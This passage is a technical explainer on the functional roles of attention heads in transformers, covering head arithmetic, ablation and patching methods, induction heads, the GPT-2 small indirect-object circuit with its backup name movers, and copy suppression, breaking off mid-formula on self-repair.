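# Functional Roles of Attention Heads and Heads with Several Roles

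## What an attention head computes and what a role label claims

An attention head is a unit of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Most layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120. The notation L10H7 means layer 10, head 7, counting from zero.

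Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often give an attention head a role label, a name for the job it seems to do. An induction head, for example, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A role label combines several claims that need separate evidence. Going through the arithmetic of a single head helps identify them.

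### One head, step by step

The usual way of describing a head comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which stay the same for every input once training ends. Leaving aside bias terms and normalisation, the head does the following at position $i$:

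1. It multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies each $x_j$, for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, by $W_K$ to get a key.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these vectors (64 in GPT-2 small). This gives one score per position.
3. It puts the scores through a softmax: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one. They are the head's attention pattern at position $i$.
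4. It multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value, and adds up the values, weighted by the attention pattern.
5. It multiplies that sum by $W_O$, which brings it back to the length of the residual stream, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

In symbols, the attention pattern $A$ and the head's output $h_i$ are

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

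The four matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns frozen. In a model with attention heads and no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and only the OV circuits remain to be understood.

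The split also limits what one head can do. Suppose a head attends to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its OV circuit has the same effect wherever the head attends from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of small models.

In a toy example, the tokens are "Mary", "John" and "to", and the current token is "to". Its scaled scores against the three positions are 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let the value vectors be (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (0, 0) for "to". The weighted sum is then (0.665, 0.245). If $W_O$ maps (1, 0) to (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1) to (0, 2, 1), the head's output is (1.33, 0.49, 0.91). Adding this to a residual stream of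 (0.5, 0.5, 1) at "to" gives (1.83, 0.99, 1.91).

The 9% of attention on "to" contributed nothing because the value there was zero. If every entry of $W_O$ had the opposite sign, the attention pattern would be the same, but the head would write (−1.33, −0.49, −0.91).

### Tools for studying a head

Direct logit attribution works backwards from the prediction. The model takes the dot product of the final residual stream vector with an "unembedding" vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. This gives the token's logit, a raw score that a final softmax converts into a probability. Since the final vector is the sum of everything the components wrote, the logit is also a sum, and a head's term in it is $u_y \cdot h_i$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits this term by source position, so that position $j$ contributes $A_{ij}\, u_y \cdot W_O W_V x_j$. If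 the unembedding vectors in the toy example are (1, 0, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1, 0) for "John", the head adds 1.33 to the logit for "Mary" and 0.49 to the logit for "John", a difference of 0.84. Researchers often use logit differences because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

Direct logit attribution assumes that what a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end, which isn't always true. Janiak, Rager and colleagues studied a four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write the negative of what L0H2, a head in layer 0, wrote, and together remove about 90% of it. The researchers then built prompts whose natural next word lined up with L0H2's output, such as "bottom" after a sentence about the top shelf of a cupboard. Direct logit attribution attributed the prediction to L0H2. When they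 replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the attribution hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt to get the answer.

Ablation removes a component and measures what changes, and the result depends on what the experimenter puts in its place. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, which is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. For example, averaging over sentences with different names removes the information about which name a head is writing but keeps the information that it is writing a name. Mean ablation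 measures the effect of one average vector, while resampling, in the words of *The Hydra Effect* (2023), "averages the *effects* of different ablations".

Other components can react to an ablation and hide its effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures this repair as $D - H$, where $D$ is the loss expected if nothing else in the model responded and $H$ is the loss that actually occurs. An ablation can also be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that set a slice of the attention layer's output to zero after $W_O$ had mixed the heads together. In GPT-2 small, the resulting head effects had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

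Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copies an activation from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in": components that deal with the landmark will shift the answer between Rome and Paris, while components that only register that the text is English will not. A common score, which *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses for a model of tabular data, is

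$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}},$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean output.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each do a job alone, breaking either one has no effect, so only the sufficiency test finds them. Only the necessity test finds heads that are both needed for the job, because restoring one is not enough. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corrupted prompt can also change the result.

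Path patching intervenes only on chosen connections. An ordinary patch to a head affects everything downstream of it, whereas a path patch might change only what the head sends to the logits, or only what it sends to the queries of one later head. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. The technique comes from work on GPT-2 small, described below. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a general formalism.

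Attention patterns, direct logit attribution and ablation can all support the same description of a head, as they do for L4H6 in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026). The paper examines a transformer that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. L4H6 attends to placements in the middle columns. Direct logit attribution shows that it lowers the logits of digits already present there, and mean ablation changes the target logits by 1.43, compared with −0.17 for a control.

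### Four claims in one name

A role label usually makes four claims at once:

- an attention claim, about where the head attends;
- a writing claim, about what it adds to the residual stream when it attends there;
- an effect claim, about the difference this makes to the model's output;
- a scope claim, about the inputs on which all this holds.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who introduced the label "name mover" in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested several of these claims separately. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They gave the label to three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. For the attention claim, they found that these heads place an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To test the writing claim, they multiplied the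 residual stream at a name by the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, then checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To test the effect claim, they patched the direct path from each head to the logits and saw a large drop in the logit difference between the two names.

No one kind of evidence here can replace the others. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to the names, but they write in the opposite direction and lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. They act like the toy head with the sign of $W_O$ reversed. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would probably have given all five heads the same label.

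The writing test computes what the head would write if it attended fully to a name, so a head could pass without ever attending to a name in practice.

The effect claim is the least straightforward. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. "This head matters for the task" is therefore ambiguous, since the name movers have a large direct effect on the answer but ablating them changes the result little. Induction heads show a similar gap between attention and effect. In each of several models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) selects the five heads that attend most strongly in the induction pattern. Ablating them destroyed from 3.6% to 63.7% of the model's gain on repeated text, depending on the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) calls its attention score "observational" and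 adds an ablation measure for this reason.

A large ablation effect doesn't reveal what a head does either. Huang ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much their removal hurt a simple copying task, the kind of task that induction heads perform. On fresh examples, ablating one of the top five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random. These ablations show that the heads affect the task, but three of the five are in layer 0 and cannot be induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The evidence that the five mattered more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task was also weak in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274).

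Strong causal evidence about a head can still fail to support a specific role label. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads that select which calculation a model performs. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating a set of five heads damaged clock arithmetic far more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, and a simple classifier could read task information from the selected heads. Quirke then tested whether L0H0 carries the instruction "add" by copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a control prompt with the same operation as the target. The head was therefore carrying something about the context in general, not the instruction to add. Quirke advises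 researchers to name the exact evidence behind any claim about a head's role.

The remaining claim, about scope, is the one most often left unstated. The evidence on name movers comes mainly from sentences that Wang and colleagues generated by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The paper states this, but the label "name mover" does not, and a reader who meets the label elsewhere will tend to take it as a description of what the head does in general. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts used and support no statement about the model's behaviour outside it. The circuit that contains the name movers shows why this matters, because it also includes heads that pass the standard tests for induction heads on random repeated tokens but whose output in these sentences serves to signal the position of a name.

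Reading a role from the weights avoids the choice of prompts, but leaves open whether the role holds across contexts when the model runs on real text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored heads in Llama-3.1 8B on how strongly their OV circuits map one kind of token to another, and compared those scores with the heads' actual outputs. For copying names, the correlation was 0.95 whether or not the head could attend to the surrounding text. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head attended only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the context. Some labels therefore hold across contexts much better than others, and it's hard to tell in advance which ones.

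The most direct check is to look at a head on the full distribution, meaning ordinary text like the model's training data. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this at Anthropic, described in *HeadVis*, and concluded that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 had been called an "answer selection head" in earlier work on multiple-choice questions, but none of the pieces of ordinary text that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

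## Induction heads and the heads that complete a name

Most role labels in use today come from the discovery of induction heads in 2021 and 2022 and from the study of GPT-2 small that introduced name movers. In both cases, we can understand what one head does only by looking at what other heads have already written.

### How two heads continue a sequence

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

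Finding B is the hard part. The head has to pick out a position by the token just before it, but the embedding of B contains no information about A. A head in an earlier layer has to supply that information, so ordinary models with a single attention layer never develop induction heads.

As an example, take the tokens "lamp", "seven", "cloud", "lamp" at positions 1 to 4, after a start token at position 0:

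1. In layer 0, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The residual stream at position 2 now holds "seven" together with a record that "lamp" came just before. Position 3 gets a record of "seven", and position 4 a record of "cloud".
2. In layer 1, the induction head at position 4 computes its query from the current token, "lamp". Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so only the key at position 2 matches.
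3. Suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0. After the softmax, position 2 gets $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or about 93% of the attention.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "seven".

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the keys of the later one. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and mark the previous-token head's matrices with a $p$. The part of the attention score that matters is then

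$$e_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\, e_{j-1},$$

which should be large when the current token is the same as the token before position $j$.

They tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. They also examined the heads' weights. A matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to map a vector to one pointing the same way, so it can match tokens (in the QK circuit) or copy them (in the OV circuit). The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. This evidence is somewhat circular because the researchers had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition could just as well have had the opposite sign.

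This kind of weight analysis is much harder in larger models with MLPs, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). The term had described one half of a known mechanism in 2021, but it now covered any head that passed both tests, whatever its mechanism.

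Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and tracked it through training in dozens of models. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference jumped from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. The new behaviour also made models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

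Something else, such as a general ability to combine layers, could have arisen in the same window and caused both changes. To test this, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

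*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed the output of every induction head while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This is causal evidence in larger models, though on an artificial task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the training of a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head.

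### From a repeated name to the missing one

The other source of today's labels is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "canonical worked example" of head-level circuit discovery. The task is to give the name that comes after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One way to solve it is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

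In Wang and colleagues' data, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own IOI prompts, perhaps because it measures success differently. The right name had an average probability of 49% in Wang and colleagues' data, so another word could sometimes be more likely than either name.

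Wang and colleagues sorted 26 heads into seven classes. In the example sentence, they work as follows.

| Class | Heads | Attends | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | from the second "John" to the first | that the name is a repeat, and where the first copy is |
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | from "went" to the first "John" | a record at "went" that "John" came before |
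| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | from the second "John" to "went" | the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | from the final "to" to the second "John" | which name and position to avoid |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" |
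| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | from the final "to" to one or both names | in most cases, the name attended to |

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step they used path patching, taking the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, to find the connections that changed the logit difference most. They then looked at each head's attention pattern to see what it might be doing. The circuit is easier to follow in the order in which the model runs it.

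At the second "John", the **duplicate token heads** L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first one. Wang and colleagues found them because patching what they send to the values of the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference. They are named for their attention pattern, which also appears outside the task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, both were among the three heads that attend most to the earlier copy of the current token. L0H10, the third head in the class, did not stand out in that test. On ordinary web text, it attends mostly to the current token, but attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name.

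The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 matter through the same connection as L0H1 and L3H0, but attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Induction heads should attend this way, so the researchers looked for the previous-token heads that this requires. Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" identified L2H2 and L4H11, which also attend to the previous token more than any other heads do on random text. L5H5 and L6H9 passed both of Olsson and colleagues' tests on repeated random tokens. The other two induction heads, L5H8 and L5H9, have a looser attention pattern, and the researchers included them because they affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

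An ordinary induction head at the second "John" would promote "went" as the next word, which doesn't help here. The circuit instead uses the head's output as information about the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues gave the duplicate token and induction heads outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they saw when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the heads encode the position. For lack of time, they also didn't check the weights to see whether L0H1 and L3H0 compare tokens and copy positions.

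The four **S-inhibition heads** carry the information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. Their average attention to the second "John" is 0.51. The "S" stands for subject, here John, and they are called inhibition heads because patching their connection to the name movers' queries makes the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

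The heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is where "Mary" used to be. With outputs from such sentences, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With the positions intact but random names, it fell only to 2.45. When both signals pointed to the wrong name it was −3.16. Over six such combinations, the logit difference was approximately

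$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. It seems to be relative position, since adding text in front of the sentence changed nothing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its causal model of the task on these two signals.

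With "John" suppressed, the name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They scored above 95% on the OV-circuit copying test described earlier. In actual sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote that name (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 examples). The negative name movers scored 98% on the same copying test when Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV circuits.

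### Heads that compensate for an ablation

To find which heads compensate when all three name movers are ablated, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the ablated model. They took the eight heads with the largest effects that didn't already belong to another class and called them backup name movers, though they admit the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) behave much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends more to the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second. Although their behavior varies, the eight are grouped by how much they contribute once other heads are gone, which is a different kind of criterion from those used for the other labels.

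Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again with different prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was compensating for the removal, they held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

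Their paper also explains why the usual tests can miss such a head. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let $a$ be 1 when the backup works and 0 when it is ablated. Suppose the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\big]\,w .$$

When $q = 1$, the backup's term is zero, so ablating the backup has no effect, just as with a useless head. When $q = 0$, the whole answer $w$ depends on the backup. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much the effect of ablating it grows after the name movers are removed. This score ranks a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The response therefore depends on which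 heads are missing rather than on general damage to the model.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced the backup heads' response to their attention. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes these later heads attend less to the name. When that output is removed, they attend to the name more and so copy it more. On this explanation, a backup head needs no mechanism for detecting damage, because its query depends on the name movers' output.

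Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on at all. Instead of deleting L9H6 and L9H9, they varied the name signal in them by degrees. Let $\lambda$ be 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither name, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. They then fitted each later head's contribution to the answer with a straight line,

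$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the head contributes more as the signal from the name movers weakens. Of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11, seven fitted such a line, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, so much of the apparent repair comes from a head that normally opposes the answer and now opposes it less.

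Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until needed, which is hard to reconcile with the contribution of 0.57 they measured before any ablation. A gradual response fits that measurement better than an on-off one. But Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for a straight line is limited, because the points they used to check it lay between the points they had fitted, and many smooth curves would pass that test. L10H1 and L10H6, two of the backups that most resemble name movers, also showed no measurable response.

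Two other members of the class, L9H0 and L9H7, can't respond to ablation of the name movers. Both are in layer 9, and a head takes input only from earlier layers. All the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so ablating them can't change the output of L9H0 and L9H7. At most, the final normalisation rescales their effect on the logits. They are probably in the class only because they already had a modest effect and fell within the cut-off.

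The disagreement matters less than it seems for the backups that do respond. The ablation changes neither the weights of L10H10 nor the input sentence, but how much L10H10 contributes to the answer depends on what L9H6 and L9H9 wrote. If it were tested in the ablated model, it could reasonably be labeled a "name mover". A label that describes what a head does can therefore be true or false depending on the state of the other heads.

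Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so might reward spare capacity. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in models trained without it. Compensation also isn't limited to sentences about Mary and John. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of ordinary text, and found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* ablated ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting loss, of which 0.51 came from heads and MLPs that were neither ablated nor copy suppression heads.

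### Evidence from one family of sentences

In all 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used, one name occurs twice, another occurs once, and the name that occurs once is the answer. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from short lists of common words. In these sentences, a head that finds the indirect object is indistinguishable from one that finds the unrepeated name.

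The researchers exploited this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the gift, so that the right answer also occurred twice. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. This supports the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but it also shows how little the heads' labels explain. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, and Wang and colleagues had no explanation for what the circuit does in that case.

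Even on the original sentences, the account was incomplete. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well on this measure, so a good score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything relevant. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The account also left out the MLPs, although ablating all of those after the first layer made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

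Applying the labels to other models and texts is even riskier. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a Pythia-160M head, L2H6, that earlier work on the IOI task had labelled a previous-token head. Over 150 examples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

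The label "name mover" may be too narrow even in GPT-2 small. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where the task isn't to complete a name, most of the name movers and their backups also wrote in the direction of the correct next token. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads probably help with other predictions that depend on context, but they didn't investigate which ones.

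## Copy suppression heads and successor heads

Wang and colleagues named the negative name movers for their behaviour on sentences about gifts, which doesn't show what these heads do on other text. In 2023, two papers studied heads whose behaviour on narrow prompts was already known, this time including ordinary text. They found that a single mechanism accounts for most of the effect of L10H7, a negative name mover in GPT-2 small. They also found that L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, which maps "Monday" to "Tuesday", does several things, at least one of which is unrelated to ordered sequences.

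### How copy suppression works

*Copy Suppression* explains L10H7 in three steps. Take a text that begins "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war":

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the token's logit.

Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 3 and "war" a logit of 2.5, and these are the only two candidates. "War" then has a probability of 38%. If L10H7 places 0.6 of its attention on "love", and its OV circuit would subtract 2 from its logit at full attention, the logit of "love" falls by 1.2 and the probability of "war" rises to 67%.

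Step 2 depends on the model's current prediction, not the current token. This explains why the head seemed to work against the right answer in Wang and colleagues' sentences. The name movers in layer 9 write "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that prediction, though not by enough to change the model's answer. In ordinary text, the copied token is often wrong. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict another "Adobe", but the correct next word is "passwords".

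Copy suppression also accounts for heads that Olsson and colleagues had noticed doing the opposite of induction heads. These heads make the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token less likely. Once induction heads have predicted that token, a copy suppression head should attend to its earlier occurrence and reduce the prediction. The researchers scored heads from several model families on both behaviours, using the name task and repeated random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first on each. Someone who studied only one of the tasks could easily have concluded that the head relied on details of that task.

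### Evidence from the weights and from web text

The researchers studied L10H7's behavior on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They ranked completions by how much the head mattered and sampled from the top 5%, which accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. To see what the model predicted just before L10H7, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. They counted a completion as copy suppression if one of the model's ten most confident predictions at that stage occurred earlier in the text, that occurrence was among the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. About 80% of the sampled completions qualified.

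They then checked the weights. GPT-2 small's first MLP changes the representation of a token so much that later heads mostly work with its output instead of the original embedding. Write $\tilde e_s$ for the output of the first MLP when it receives only the token $s$, which the researchers call the effective embedding. With $u_y$ again standing for the unembedding vector of token $y$, the two tests use

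$$\text{OV}_{y,s} = u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, \tilde e_s, \qquad \text{QK}_{t,s} = u_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \tilde e_s .$$

The OV matrix gives the change in the logit of $y$ when the head attends fully to $s$. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entries, where $y = s$, should be the most negative. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

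L10H7's QK matrix has a predicted token on the query side and a token in the text on the key side. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary, so when the model predicts "love", the head attends to "love" in the text. Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, L10H7 might instead simply attend to copies of the current token, as a duplicate token head does. The match was much weaker with effective embeddings on both sides, which counts against that explanation.

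### The ablation behind the 76.9% figure

Both weight tests use idealised inputs that contain one token each. To measure how much of the head's behaviour in real text follows from copy suppression, the researchers designed an ablation that deletes everything else. It has two parts:

- For the OV circuit, they took what the head writes from each source token and kept only its component along that token's own unembedding vector, and only where that component was negative. All the head can then do is lower the tokens it attends to.
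- For the QK circuit, they kept the head's contribution from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the contributions from all other source tokens with averages.

They compared the model's output with and without the ablation using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\bar D_{\text{keep}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect entirely, then

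$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{keep}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}} .$$

With both the OV and QK restrictions applied, 76.9% of L10H7's effect remained on OpenWebText. The OV restriction alone left 81.1%, and the QK restriction alone left 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, 88.1% remained under both restrictions. The calculation covers only L10H7's direct effect on the logits, but this path accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss. Ablating the direct path raised the loss by about 0.010, compared with 0.0016 for all the indirect paths.

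The QK part of the ablation behind the 76.9% figure tests where L10H7 attends but not why, because it keeps the head's real attention weights on strongly predicted tokens. In a stricter version, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the component of the residual stream along each source token's unembedding vector. This preserved only 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments such as treating related forms of a word together. Something else in the residual stream therefore affects where L10H7 attends, but the researchers don't know what.

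The share of the head's effect that the mechanism explains also depends on the measure. It is 82% for the average change in loss, but only 45% for the absolute change in loss on each token. One reason for the gap is that L10H7 sometimes changes the logit of a very unlikely token, which hardly affects the KL divergence but does affect the loss if that token comes next. The scores also have a high baseline, because the QK and OV ablations preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other late heads that have no copy suppression role. None scored as high as L10H7, but a score of 50% is not evidence that half of what a head does is copy suppression.

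The word "copy" is slightly too narrow for what L10H7 does. In 42% of the cases where the head gave a token substantial attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. The most suppressed token was usually closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The researchers suggest that the head suppresses a small family of related tokens.

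### Suppression and self-repair

Copy suppression explains why L10H7 opposes the right answer less once the name movers are removed. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress.

To measure how much this adds to self-repair, meaning the compensation by later components, the researchers ablated the name movers and recorded the direct contribution of every later component to the logit difference, before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of self-repair that comes from component $c$ is

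$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

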